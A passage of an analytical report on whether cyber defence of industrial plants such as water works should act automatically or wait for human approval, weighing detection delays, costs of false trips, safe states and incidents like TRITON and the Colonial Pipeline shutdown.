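Joshi mentions two incidents from 2026. In July, US authorities warned that attackers had manipulated internet-connected controllers in water, energy and municipal systems, which disrupted operations and cost money. In the autumn, cyberattacks hit refrigeration units at several Swedish supermarkets. He doesn't say how long detection or response took in either case, so neither shows whether approval was too slow. Frozen food takes time to thaw after a freezer's compressor stops, so a shop has some time to respond, provided someone notices the temperature rising.

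### Faster, more numerous and easier to notice

In an alert on 30 November 2026, CISA wrote that tools for running attacks with AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks more than the tactics used or the weaknesses exploited. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, a consultancy's summary of the recent warnings, reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools, some in critical infrastructure. A week before CISA's alert, the UK's NCSC reported a marked rise in such attacks and judged that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capabilities.

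This sometimes reassures defenders, because familiar precautions still work against familiar tactics. It is less reassuring for anyone who relies on human approval, because the timing test measures speed. Ampyx Cyber describes a campaign, investigated by Microsoft, in which a group using one of the tools tried to log in to the cloud services of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases the group had privileged access less than three hours after first contact. A committee could act within three hours if it heard about the attack in the first two, but few committees hear that early.

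The scale of an attack can also slow approval, because alerts have to wait for the supervisor. In the first row of the timeline, the supervisor finishes at minute 13. If a false alarm is already waiting when the real alert arrives, and checking it also takes seven minutes, the supervisor finishes at minute 20 and misses the deadline by four minutes. These figures are again illustrative. Medairy and Turner expect AI attacks to produce more alerts from more directions at once, and warn that slow, quiet intrusions are the most likely to get lost among them.

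However, fast attackers are easier to spot. Google's investigators saw an AI agent test its permissions 27 times in 23 seconds, a pace few human users would match. The NCSC also found the current attacks noisy and detectable, though it expects attackers to become stealthier. This noise helps only plants that monitor their networks. If it sets off an early alarm there, *D* shrinks along with *H*, and a supervisor may keep up with a faster attacker.

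### How late the alarm usually is

Most plants don't detect intrusions within minutes. Zorz reports that in the 2026 SANS survey of 696 industrial security practitioners, 34 per cent had suffered an incident in their control systems in the past year, and 72 per cent of those incidents caused downtime. Defenders detected 41 per cent of the incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in both 2024 and 2025. This was the first time detection had slowed since SANS began tracking it.

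If an intrusion takes a full day to detect, a 45-minute approval adds about 3 per cent to that time, so removing the approval would rarely change the result. The money for removing it might be better spent on monitoring. Dedicated detection tools for industrial systems caught 38 per cent of the incidents, more than any other method, but 43 per cent of respondents named budget as the main obstacle to expanding them.

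The survey counts incidents without weighting them by severity, so a minor infection that nobody noticed for a week counts as much as an attack on a turbine. This limit favours supporters of automatic response, because approval time could matter a great deal in the few attacks that do the most harm, even if it is irrelevant in most others. A utility can't tell from these figures how often it would face one of the narrow range of cases where only a faster decision helps.

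### Where the approval time goes

The committee at the water works spends only part of its 44 minutes thinking. Medairy and Turner list approval chains, organisational silos and fragmented ownership among the things that hold defenders back. The table divides the 44 minutes into plausible steps, with illustrative times.

| Step | Minutes | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst reads the alarm and checks the login | 8 | Records of logins and booked work on one screen |
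| The analyst finds out who is responsible for the dosing controller | 6 | A current list of equipment and owners |
| Someone reaches the plant manager at home | 10 | Authority for a person on shift |
| Everyone joins a call and hears the facts | 8 | Authority for a person on shift |
| Security and operations settle which of them decides | 7 | A written rule |
| The group weighs its options and decides | 5 | Rehearsal |

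Finding people and establishing who may decide takes four of the six steps and a total of 31 minutes. The utility could remove most of that delay in advance without giving software any authority.

The argument between security and operations is the hardest to predict, because the security lead sees the logins while the control room sees the process, and neither may know who makes the final decision. POWER Magazine's *The Blind Operator Trap* (2026) calls this problem in power plants a "decision void".

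Exercises should expose this before an attack does, but they often leave out the people who run the process. Security leaders in the SANS survey said they required office IT security staff to attend 83 per cent of exercises for industrial incidents, but required plant managers, engineers and operators to attend only 58 per cent. SANS cautions that its sample of leaders was small. Many plants also depend on what a few people know. Of the survey's respondents, 68 per cent said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. If one of those veterans is on holiday, the committee may take longer than 44 minutes or decide without the person who understands the valve.

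Medairy and Turner propose graded authority. Software could quarantine a suspicious file on its own and revoke a login once one person had confirmed, but people would still make high-risk decisions, following a script with agreed trigger conditions. So even the company whose figures make the strongest case against slow approval would leave the riskiest decisions to people, and these surely include stopping a city's water treatment. Its 45-minute figure is better evidence against approval by committee than against approval by a supervisor with a script.

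Without the 31 minutes of searching and arguing, the illustrative committee needs 13 minutes for the checks and the decision. If the alarm comes at minute 5 and acting takes one minute, the response ends at minute 19, too late to prevent harm at minute 16. If the alarm comes at minute 20, the response ends at minute 34, two minutes before the bad dose reaches the outlet valve once the water's travel time is counted.

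## Whether the safe state is safe

Even when software stops a dosing pump before an attacker can tamper with it, the benefit depends on what happens next. Each process has its own safe state, and most last only until something runs out, such as stored water, generator fuel or the pressure in a pipe. This weakens the case for automatic response, which is based on the assumption that a mistaken trip does limited damage because it ends in a safe state.

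### Stopping in five different services

The durations in this table are rough and vary widely between sites. Those for the water works are illustrative.

| Service | What stopping means | What it can harm | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch chemical reactor | Feeds stop while cooling and stirring continue | Chemicals already in the vessel may keep reacting and overheat | Hours or days, but perhaps only minutes if cooling fails |
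| Gas pipeline | Compressors stop and valves shut, with gas still in the pipe | Homes lose heating once the pressure drops, and crews must visit each one to restore the gas safely | Hours to a day or two, less in cold weather |
| Invented water works | Dosing stops and the outlet valve shuts | Taps and fire hydrants run dry once the tanks are empty | 12 hours with full tanks |
| Nuclear power station | Control rods end the chain reaction while pumps keep cooling the fuel | The grid loses a large generator at once, and the fuel can melt if cooling fails | Indefinitely, while the cooling works |
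| Hospital electricity supply | Generators take over within seconds, because the hospital can't do without power | Patients on ventilators or in surgery, if the generators fail | Until the fuel runs out, often after two to four days |

Some equipment usually has to keep running after a process is stopped. In July 1976, workers at a chemical plant near Seveso in Italy interrupted a batch, turned off the stirrer and left for the weekend. Several hours later the mixture overheated, and the reactor released a cloud containing dioxin over nearby towns. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed, but three of them melted down after the tsunami flooded the generators that powered their cooling.

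A safe state can also depend on another company. A hospital on generators needs fuel deliveries, and a power station may need water from a utility that has just shut its outlet valve. An operator who approves a shutdown in advance has to know what must keep running, who supplies it, and whether that supplier might be under attack at the same time.

### The hazards of shutting down and starting up

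Engineers design most instruments and procedures for steady running. During a shutdown or startup, temperatures and pressures move through ranges that the plant normally avoids, valves stand in unusual positions, and staff carry out steps they may perform once a year. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, has estimated that accidents are five times as common during startup as during normal operation, and the US Chemical Safety Board has repeated the figure. A false trip therefore adds some risk of an accident to the lost output. The estimate doesn't measure how much, because it covers planned startups as well as those that follow a trip.

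The best-known example of an accident during a restart is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers were restarting a unit after maintenance and overfilled a tower while its level gauge showed the level falling. A crew restarting a plant after a cyberattack would have even less reason to trust its gauges and would need to check far more before starting.

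An emergency stop also tends to leave a plant in a worse condition than a planned stop does, because nobody has drained the pipes or finished the batch. At the water works, the danger is mostly in the mains. If the tanks run dry and the pressure drops, dirty groundwater can enter through leaks, and customers may have to boil their water for days after supply returns. Opening the outlet valve too quickly can cause a pressure surge that bursts old pipes.

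### When many machines protect themselves at once

An automatic disconnection, or trip, can protect a machine but harm the network it belongs to. A generator trips when the voltage rises too high, because staying connected could damage it. If many generators trip at once, the grid may collapse.

That happened in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. It was not a cyberattack: the Spanish government's inquiry found no evidence of one, and the official European investigation traced the blackout to weak control of voltage and to the way generators disconnected. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from the association of European grid operators, describes the panel of 49 experts that investigated, led by two from grid operators the blackout had not affected. Their findings in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) include this sequence:

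| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first three events removed about 2,000 megawatts. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the blackout then cut off the entire load of both countries, more than 31,000 megawatts.

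The disconnections spread because of reactive power, a component of alternating current that does no useful work but affects the voltage. Many generators had been absorbing it, which held the voltage down. When they disconnected, the voltage rose, which disconnected more generators. The panel found that many protection settings did not follow the rules or did not match what the system needed. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, close to the level at which generators disconnect, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts.

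Automatic load shedding kept the British grid from collapsing in 2019, but it activated in Spain and Portugal without stopping the collapse. Disconnecting customers corrects a shortage of generation. It also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, and the voltage was already too high. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind. A response that engineers chose calmly and tested thoroughly can still be unsuited to the emergency that occurs.

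The same investigation contains some of the best evidence for acting automatically. Spain's grid has shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but operators had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E found there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic switching might have helped, even though automatic disconnection did harm.

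Restarting the grid took much longer than its collapse. Digital Substation reports that it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Power Peak Digest reports that the first attempts to start power stations without any outside supply, known as a black start, failed and that some lines tripped repeatedly during the restoration.

Automatic cyber defence could cause a similar cascade, because many plants buy the same product. If an update made one supplier's software treat a routine message as hostile, every solar farm using it might disconnect within a second. The Polish authorities judged that their grid could have survived the loss of all 30 farms attacked in December 2025, but a popular product might protect several hundred. The owner of one farm can't judge this risk from its own site. The grid operator would have to limit how much generation may disconnect at once, for instance by making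 sites respond in turn.

### An attack on the safety system itself

The sequence at the water works also assumes that the equipment that carries out the trip will behave as engineers programmed it to. In 2017, intruders used malware now called TRITON to attack that kind of equipment at a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), an American analysis of the incident, describes how they tried to reprogram the controllers of the plant's safety instrumented system.

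The plant tripped twice. According to an account that InfoSec News circulated, a safety system halted it in June, and people there blamed a mechanical fault. The hacking podcast Darknet Diaries adds that the manufacturer examined the equipment and found nothing wrong, and that the plant soon restarted. On the evening of 4 August, emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline again. E&E News's *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (2019) names the site as Petro Rabigh and reports that the control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. It reports that two systems tripped, whereas the podcast says six did. After the second trip, the owners called in investigators, who found the malicious software.

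In one sense the safety system worked, which is how Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* interprets the incident. A check on the controllers' code failed, and the system shut the plant down, as it should when it can no longer rely on its own program. But InfoSec News attributes the attack's discovery to a flaw in the intruders' code. With better code, they might have left a safety system that looked healthy but ignored a dangerous pressure, a possibility Chemical Processing also warns of.

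A trip is deterministic only while the controller is running the program that engineers tested. Connecting defence software to the safety system may make the safety system easier to attack. If the software sends its trip command over a network, an intruder who takes over the software also gains a route to the safety controllers. A pair of wires that can only request a trip is better. An intruder could still use the wires to stop the plant, which would be harmful, but not to change how the safety system responds when pressure rises.

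There should also be a second way to stop. CISA and its partners advise considering an early stop if an intruder reaches the safety network, and TRITON supports that advice. But the shutdown can't then depend on the controllers the intruder has reached. At the water works, a power cutoff switch on the dosing pump and a manual valve would both still work.

The June trip put the plant into its safe state but did not alert staff to an intruder, so the attack had two more months to develop. If staff mistake a trip for a mechanical fault, it protects the plant only until they restart it.

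### Five days without the Colonial pipeline

In May 2021, people shut down the Colonial Pipeline as a precaution, and the shutdown caused most of the public harm. The pipeline runs 5,500 miles from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor and carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021) is the company's account, given to Congress by its chief executive.

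Just before five in the morning on Friday 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network and told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered the whole pipeline to stop. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed it along all 5,500 miles by 6:10. Blount said that everyone in the company, including field operators, had authority to stop work if they thought the safety of its systems was at risk. Standing authority of this kind suits human approval, and it let staff stop the whole pipeline about 70 minutes after the note was found, without consulting a committee.

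Nobody knew how far the attack had spread, and the supervisor wanted to keep the malicious software from reaching the OT network, if it hadn't already. In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Blount said that the company probably didn't know for days whether the intruders could control the pipeline. A month after the attack, the company's investigators had found no evidence that the intruders had entered the OT network.

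That doesn't make the order a mistake, since the supervisor had to decide without this knowledge, and nobody knows what would have happened if the pipeline had kept running. Automation might have saved an hour at the start of the five-day stoppage, but a tested way to run the pipeline in isolation from the office network could have saved much more.

Holding the pipeline in its safe state took a lot of work. Colonial kept it under pressure so it could restart sooner, and staff went out to read gauges by hand. They also drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect it, because at first they couldn't rule out a physical attack. Some local lines were running under manual control within hours. The company began to return all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Average US retail gasoline price exceeds $3/gal for first time* (2021) dates the return to normal operations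 to 15 May.

Drivers still faced fuel shortages after the pipeline restarted. On 13 May, the day after the restart began, about 70 per cent of filling stations in North Carolina had no fuel, along with about half of those in Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia. These shares were higher than the day before, according to data from the tracking firm GasBuddy cited by BOE Report (2021). The number of empty stations peaked at more than 15,000. It was still 11,667 on 17 May, when the pipeline was moving fuel at normal levels, according to Claims Journal's *US Gas Stations Still Shut, Prices at 7-Year High on Slow Recovery* (2021).

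Part of the delay is physical, because fuel moves through the pipeline at about 120 miles a day, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (2021). No refineries between Alabama and the mid-Atlantic produce much transport fuel, and petrol stocks in the southern coastal states were already 9 per cent below their five-year average. The main alternative pipeline carries less than a third as much as Colonial.

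Panic buying made the shortage worse. Blount told the Senate that people had filled rubbish bags with petrol and fought in queues. A water company could face the same problem, since customers who hear that treatment has stopped will fill their baths. If this raised demand by half, the 12 hours of stored water in the example would last only eight.

Colonial couldn't easily run the whole system by hand. Many of the older workers who knew how were retiring, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*, and executives decided it would be faster to pay the $4.4 million ransom and restart under computer control. The US pipeline safety regulator later argued that poor planning for manual operation had made the shortages worse. In *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, the law firm Vinson & Elkins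 objects that an operator may reasonably want to assess a situation before deciding what to run by hand. Both points can be right, because preparing for manual operation gives an operator that option without obliging it to use it.

### Running in isolation

Governments now ask operators to prepare to run in isolation, a state between normal operation and full shutdown. In its first *CI Fortify* guidance, from October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate advised that operators should be able to isolate their vital OT from all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild it completely if isolation fails. CISA started its own programme under the same name in May 2026. The American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026) describes isolation under that programme as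 a way for essential services to continue instead of shutting down completely. According to CISA, the two agencies published joint advice with the FBI and international partners in July.

That advice, in Australian Signals Directorate (2026), includes a graduated plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company:

1. People working remotely lose access to the OT.
2. Staff on the premises lose remote access to it too.
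3. The company cuts all links between its OT and its other networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other organisations' OT.
5. It isolates its OT completely.

The agencies want operators to define the trigger for each step in advance, but don't specify whether a person or software should act on it. The plan is therefore compatible with all three views of automatic response. The first step is the safest one for software to take, because the process rarely depends on someone working from home. The later steps interrupt automatic exchanges with other utilities, so staff need to know that they will have to take over work that computers normally do.

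Isolation can also fail if a control network depends on the office network for its clock or for checking passwords, and nobody may notice this until the link is gone. The agencies therefore recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one alone may miss dependencies it shares with the others. During a long isolation, systems fall behind on security updates, and staff may carry an infection in on a memory stick. Where sites are spread over a wide area, complete physical isolation may not be possible.

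Isolation also does not undo changes an intruder has already made, such as tripling the chlorine dose at the water works. The Australian guidance recommends having the ability to rebuild partly because malicious changes may take effect after the links are down.

The table compares the main alternatives at the water works.

| Response | What continues | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation with local operation | Normal treatment, under the controllers' own programs | Controllers that the intruder has not altered |
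| Reduced output | Treatment of less water at a fixed dose, which leaves more time to test each batch | Customers who use less, or another source |
| Manual running | Treatment with staff setting the pump and testing samples by hand | Enough trained people for every shift |
| Full stop | Supply from the tanks | A restart before they are empty |

Staff might use several safe states in turn, stopping a pump, restarting it by hand at a low output, and returning it to local automatic control once they have reloaded the controllers. Power companies sometimes use a similar fallback called islanding, in which part of a grid disconnects from the rest and supplies its own customers. An island works only if local generation can match local demand, so some customers may lose power when it forms.

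Manual operation has a time limit too, and few respondents in the SANS survey said they could sustain it for more than two days. Operators can also expect to compete for vendors, fuel and chemicals in a crisis, according to the joint guidance. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that CISA's programme is not binding but tells operators to assume that phone networks, the internet and vendors may be unreliable. Under that assumption, a water works could not rely on a recovery plan that begins with phoning the vendor.

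### Twelve hours of water and a three-day recovery

In the earlier timeline, staff at the water works began to restart treatment about three hours after the trip. Suppose instead that the intruder altered both controllers, and that rebuilding them and testing the water takes three days. If the tanks were full at 03:12, they run dry at 15:12 the same day, and customers have no water for the next 60 hours. The March agreement leaves even less margin, because it allows software to stop the pump when the tanks are only half full, and they would then be empty by 09:12.

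Saving water and treating some of it by hand both stretch the supply. Let *S* be the hours of storage at normal demand, *u* the share of normal demand that customers still use, and *m* the share of normal demand that the plant can meet in the meantime. As long as *u* is greater than *m*, the tanks last

*T* = *S* / (*u* − *m*).

With 12 hours of storage, and again with illustrative figures, this gives:

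| Customers use | The plant supplies | The tanks last |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of normal demand | Nothing | 12 hours |
| 70% | Nothing | 17 hours |
| 70% | 40% | 40 hours |
| 70% | 55% | 80 hours |

Asking customers to save water gains only five hours. In the last row, the tanks last the full three days, but only if manual treatment begins at once. If calling in staff and starting treatment takes four hours, the tanks last about 65 hours, seven fewer than needed. If the tanks were only half full, they would last just 40 hours, even with manual treatment starting immediately at 55 per cent.

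A long recovery also raises the level of confidence the software needs before it acts. The earlier threshold of 5 per cent was based on a trip causing only one night's lost treatment. If one trip in five led to dry taps, and dry taps did ten times the harm of a lost night, the average trip would do as much harm as 2.8 lost nights, and the threshold would rise to 14 per cent.

A real attack on the controllers would mean days of rebuilding whether or not the software stopped the pump, so supporters of automatic response can fairly argue that not all of those days should count against the trip. However, Colonial's pipeline was down for five days without any sign that the intruders had reached its controls. A false alarm can also cause a long stop if staff can't quickly show that it was false.

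The envelope for the water works therefore needs several conditions that the March agreement left out:

- **Hours of supply:** the software may stop the pump only if the tanks hold enough water, at current demand, to last until staff can start manual treatment, with a reserve for fires. The starting time should come from a rehearsal.
- **A plan for the full recovery:** manual output, lower demand and any outside supply must together cover three days, or however long a rebuild takes in tests.
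- **A deadline for people:** well before the tanks run out, a named person must choose between restarting, treating by hand and bringing in water. The pump must not restart by itself when the deadline passes.
- **Critical customers:** the plan sets a minimum supply for the hospital and the fire service, and specifies where it will come from.
- **Another way to stop:** staff can cut power to the pump and shut the outlet valve even if an intruder controls both controllers.

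If staff have never treated water by hand, they have no tested starting time to put in the first condition. Until they have one, the utility would do better to let software close the gateway but have a person decide whether to stop the pump, and to fit a controller that refuses any dose outside the approved range.

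## False alarms and attacks that provoke a shutdown

A stop that leaves taps dry does far more harm than one that staff reverse within hours, so how confident the software must be before it acts depends on the plant as well as the alarm. The earlier rule, *p* > *C* / *L*, holds only if a trip prevents all the harm of a real attack, and often it prevents only part. If an intruder has already reprogrammed a controller, the utility faces days of repairs even if the pump stops in time.

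### How likely an attack has to be

As before, *C* is the cost of a stop, *L* the loss from an attack if nobody stops the plant, and *p* the probability that the alarm is right. Let *r* be the share of the loss that stopping averts. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. Stopping costs *C* for certain, plus whatever loss it fails to avert. It is therefore the cheaper choice when

*C* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* < *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

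Suppose a stop at the invented water works costs $200,000, an attack would cost $20 million, and stopping averts 80 per cent of that loss. Software should then stop the pump if the probability of a real attack is above 1.25 per cent. These illustrative figures make an attack 100 times as costly as a stop, compared with 20 times in the earlier example.

Real attacks are so rare that a single alarm can fall short of even a 1.25 per cent threshold. If the works has one attack in ten years and one false alarm a month, only one of its 121 alarms in that time signals a real attack. The chance that any given alarm is real is about 0.8 per cent, which is too low to justify a trip. Stopping for all 121 would cost $24.2 million and avert $16 million in losses.

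This result depends heavily on a guess about how often attacks happen. With one attack every five years, the chance rises to 1.6 per cent and the same alarm justifies a trip. No single utility has enough experience of attacks to know which attack rate is closer to the truth.

With a second indicator, the decision to stop depends much less on the guess. Suppose the software also requires a forbidden command before it raises an alarm, and that this removes 19 in 20 false alarms without missing any attack. Six false alarms and one real one remain over the ten years, so about 14 per cent of alarms are real. The seven stops cost $1.4 million and prevent $16 million in losses. Stopping would still be worthwhile if attacks came only once a century. Even so, the plant manager would have to explain a false trip about every 20 months.

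The single alarm may still justify a cheaper action. If closing the vendor's gateway costs $5,000 in staff time and averts a fifth of the loss, its threshold is 0.125 per cent, well below the 0.8 per cent of the time that the alarm is right. This arithmetic supports graded authority, because the same evidence can justify one action but not another.

### Indicators that fail together

The improvement from 0.8 to 14 per cent requires the second indicator to remove false alarms that the first has raised. A supplier may have tested the second indicator on ordinary traffic instead. If the first indicator flags an unfamiliar login and the second flags activity at an unusual hour, the vendor's engineer working late from a hotel will set off both.

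| Share of false alarms that the second indicator removes | False alarms left in ten years | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 19 in 20 | 6 | 14% |
| Half | 60 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 5 | 96 | 1.0% |

With these illustrative figures, a second indicator that removes only one false alarm in five leaves the chance below the threshold. The utility can work out the share removed from its own records, by checking what the second indicator showed each time the first was wrong.

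A utility that judged the system only by how often its alarms were right would hardly notice the harm from missed attacks. If the second indicator misses four attacks in ten, an alarm from both indicators is still right about 9 per cent of the time, well above the threshold. But the average loss averted over ten years falls from $16 million to $9.6 million.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates this imbalance with a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be right, even a detector that misses nothing can wrongly flag no more than about one record in 100,000. If the detector catches only 70 per cent of intrusive records at the same false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms falls only to 58 per cent.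 Whether operators can believe an alarm therefore depends largely on the false-alarm rate, although missed attacks still reduce the protection the system gives.

### What waiting does to the threshold

Delay lowers *r*, because a late stop averts less. If *r* falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the threshold doubles to 2.5 per cent. If *r* falls to 5 per cent, the threshold reaches 20 per cent, and even the alarm from two indicators no longer justifies a trip. At the water works, *r* might stay high until wrongly dosed water reaches the outlet valve, then fall quickly.

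Waiting for more evidence raises *p* if the attack is real, but may also lower *r*. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* examines how long to wait after an alarm. It derives the best waiting time and, because that is hard to apply, a simpler short-sighted rule. In simulations, the simpler rule did better than several common policies, including acting after a fixed number of alarms. The study concerns computer users who may be hackers, so its model doesn't include physical processes such as a tank filling with badly dosed water. A plant would need to add a deadline based on the process.

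### How many false alarms to expect

One false alarm a month is a demanding standard. A detector that checks the plant once a minute makes about 44,000 checks a month, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 44 of them. The learned policy in Ghanem's simulated factory raised 11 false alarms a day.

Laboratory results also carry over poorly to real plants. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) added disturbances like those an attacker might cause to recordings of normal operation from a simulated chemical process and a real liquid-sodium facility. He then tested 11 detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. On the simulator, the older statistical methods detected six of seven moderately severe disturbances every time. On the real facility, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural networks did worst. The detectors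 ranked broadly similarly on both, so a simulator may help a utility choose between products, but it can't supply the numbers for the threshold calculation.

Test data can also make alarms look far more reliable than they would be in use. In *Data4Cyber* (2026), a study based on power-grid data, two detectors caught every attack, and 70 per cent of their alarms were correct, but they also flagged 64 per cent of normal records. The share of correct alarms was that high only because about 60 per cent of the test records came from attacks. If one record in a thousand came from an attack, fewer than 0.2 per cent of the alarms would be correct. A detector that took account of the physical process had a false-alarm rate of 11 per cent, much better but still far too high for an automatic trip.

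The type of detector matters too. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) tested ways to recognise floods of traffic that overwhelm a network. One combined a neural network with a small decision tree that applies at most five yes-or-no tests. In one run, it missed almost no attacks and wrongly flagged 0.61 per cent of normal samples. If one sample in a thousand came from an attack, about 14 per cent of its alarms would be for real attacks.

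The researchers then tested the detectors on traffic from a different day, most of it from kinds of flood absent from their training data. The neural network's false-alarm rate, which they had set at 1 per cent, rose to 45 per cent, while the tree's stayed at 0.4 per cent. The way the benchmark mixes normal and attack records may explain part of the rise. The result is still a reason not to let a learned model trip a plant just because it met a false-alarm target during development.

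*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of research on industrial intrusion detection, finds that studies rarely report false alarms per unit of time or the delay before detection. A utility needs the false alarm rate to estimate *p* and the delay to estimate *r*. It may have to measure both itself by running the detector for months without letting it act, and recording when it would have stopped the plant.

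Staff also change the detector over time by writing exceptions into its rules to reduce false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a real security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01 per cent corresponded to true attacks, and nearly half were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a business reason. The exceptions written in response accumulate and persist. Each may also hide an attack that resembles the permitted activity, so a trip condition's miss rate may change after it has passed the calculation.

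### When the KTH agent resets a tank

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, studied an office network whose automated defender could only block the public gateway, which ended any intrusion but also cut off customers. The defender saw counts of alerts and login attempts, not the intruder. Here too, the best policy was to keep the service running until the evidence crossed a threshold. In their model, an intrusion had a one-in-five chance of starting at each step until it began, so attacks were common. The same evidence would be much less likely to indicate an attack at a plant where operators expect one in ten years.

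*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) extended this work to the emulated plant with two water tanks described earlier, where an agent decides every 30 seconds whether to reset any equipment.

Le and Stadler had to assign a penalty to each outcome. The penalty is 10 points for every interval in which the attacker has corrupted a tank process, 3 points for resetting a tank process and 2 for resetting a supervisory computer. One of their comparison strategies resets a tank process when the expected penalty for leaving it alone exceeds the penalty for resetting it, that is, when the chance of tampering is above 30 per cent. This is the threshold rule with *C* = 3, *L* = 10 and *r* = 1.

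The best learned agent outperformed this strategy in simulation, probably because it also considered consequences in later intervals. In the emulated plant, it did nearly as well as a defender that could see everything. This held for all three kinds of attacker, including one that avoided recently reset equipment and looked for another route.

The researchers chose the points rather than measuring losses, and a different process could need very different values. A reset that briefly interrupts a water tank might be harmless, but the same interruption could be dangerous in a chemical reactor. Le and Stadler also leave out operational safety, rely on a model of the attacker, and assume that resets take effect at once.

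Every evaluation run included an attacker, so the results don't show how often the agent would reset a plant that nobody was attacking, the figure a utility would most need. At one judgement every 30 seconds, an agent that was wrong once in 10,000 judgements would interrupt the plant about twice a week.

### Turning the stop into the attack

An automatic stop can give an intruder a new way to do harm. An intruder who can't control the dosing pump may still be able to produce the signs that set off the alarm, causing the defence to shut down the water works. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) warns that an automatic response can harm an organisation's work whether it is abused or mistaken.

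In this calculation, *p* must be the probability of an attack that stopping would prevent, which may be much lower than the probability that an intruder is present. An alarm can correctly detect an intruder who has no means of causing the $20 million loss and wants only the shutdown, in which case stopping would not prevent any loss.

None of the incidents described earlier involved attackers deliberately provoking a shutdown, but the Saudi petrochemical plant tripped twice while intruders were tampering with its safety controllers, apparently without intending to trip it. Human approval doesn't remove the problem. Colonial's staff stopped the pipeline because of a ransom note in the office network, although the intruders apparently never reached the pipeline's controls. However, people can learn from the first deception, while a fixed trigger will respond the same way until someone changes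 it.

The best protection is to require a physical signal that the intruder can't easily falsify before shutting anything down. The water works could measure the flow of chlorine from the dosing pump with a separate sensor, wired directly to the trip logic. A suspicious login alone would then not stop the pump. An intruder would have to change the actual dose to provoke a shutdown, and by then a stop would probably be justified. A flow sensor also detects a wrong dose before the badly dosed water reaches a sensor at the outlet valve, so the plant loses little time. It does not help against an intruder who keeps the dose within normal limits, as Blakely's milder disturbances do by design.

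A cap on how much may stop at once limits the damage from any single provocation. A water works with two treatment lines could let software stop one but require a person to approve stopping the second. The invented water works has only one line, so a cap would help it only as part of an agreement with neighbouring utilities that could supply its customers. The equipment that enforces a cap should be separate from the defence software, or an intruder who controls the software could remove the cap. The drawback of a cap is that in a real attack the second line keeps running until someone decides whether to stop it.

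Rate limits reduce the harm from repeated stops. Suppose each provoked stop lasts three hours and the plant can treat 25 per cent more water than customers use, so each hour of normal running adds only a quarter of an hour's supply to the tanks. Three stops with an hour of treatment between them would reduce a full 12-hour reserve to 3.5 hours. The March agreement would allow all three, since the tanks would be just over half full when the third began. If software could stop the pump only once before a person had reviewed what happened, the reserve would not fall below nine hours without somebody's consent.

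An intruder might try to use up that allowance with a false alarm and then attack while the software could no longer stop the pump. The works could guard against this by keeping a qualified person on site until it restores the allowance. The controller should also keep refusing doses outside the approved range, since this doesn't interrupt treatment and needs no limit on how often it happens.

Repeated alarms could also lead staff to switch the defence off. Axelsson cites old advice about burglar alarms, which suggests that guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to ignore a real one. A utility should therefore investigate a series of false trips as a possible attack before it makes the trigger less sensitive.

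### Defensive software that fails without an alarm

Defensive software can also cause an outage when nothing has set off an alarm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its Windows software that crashed 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not restart normally, and staff often had to repair them one by one.

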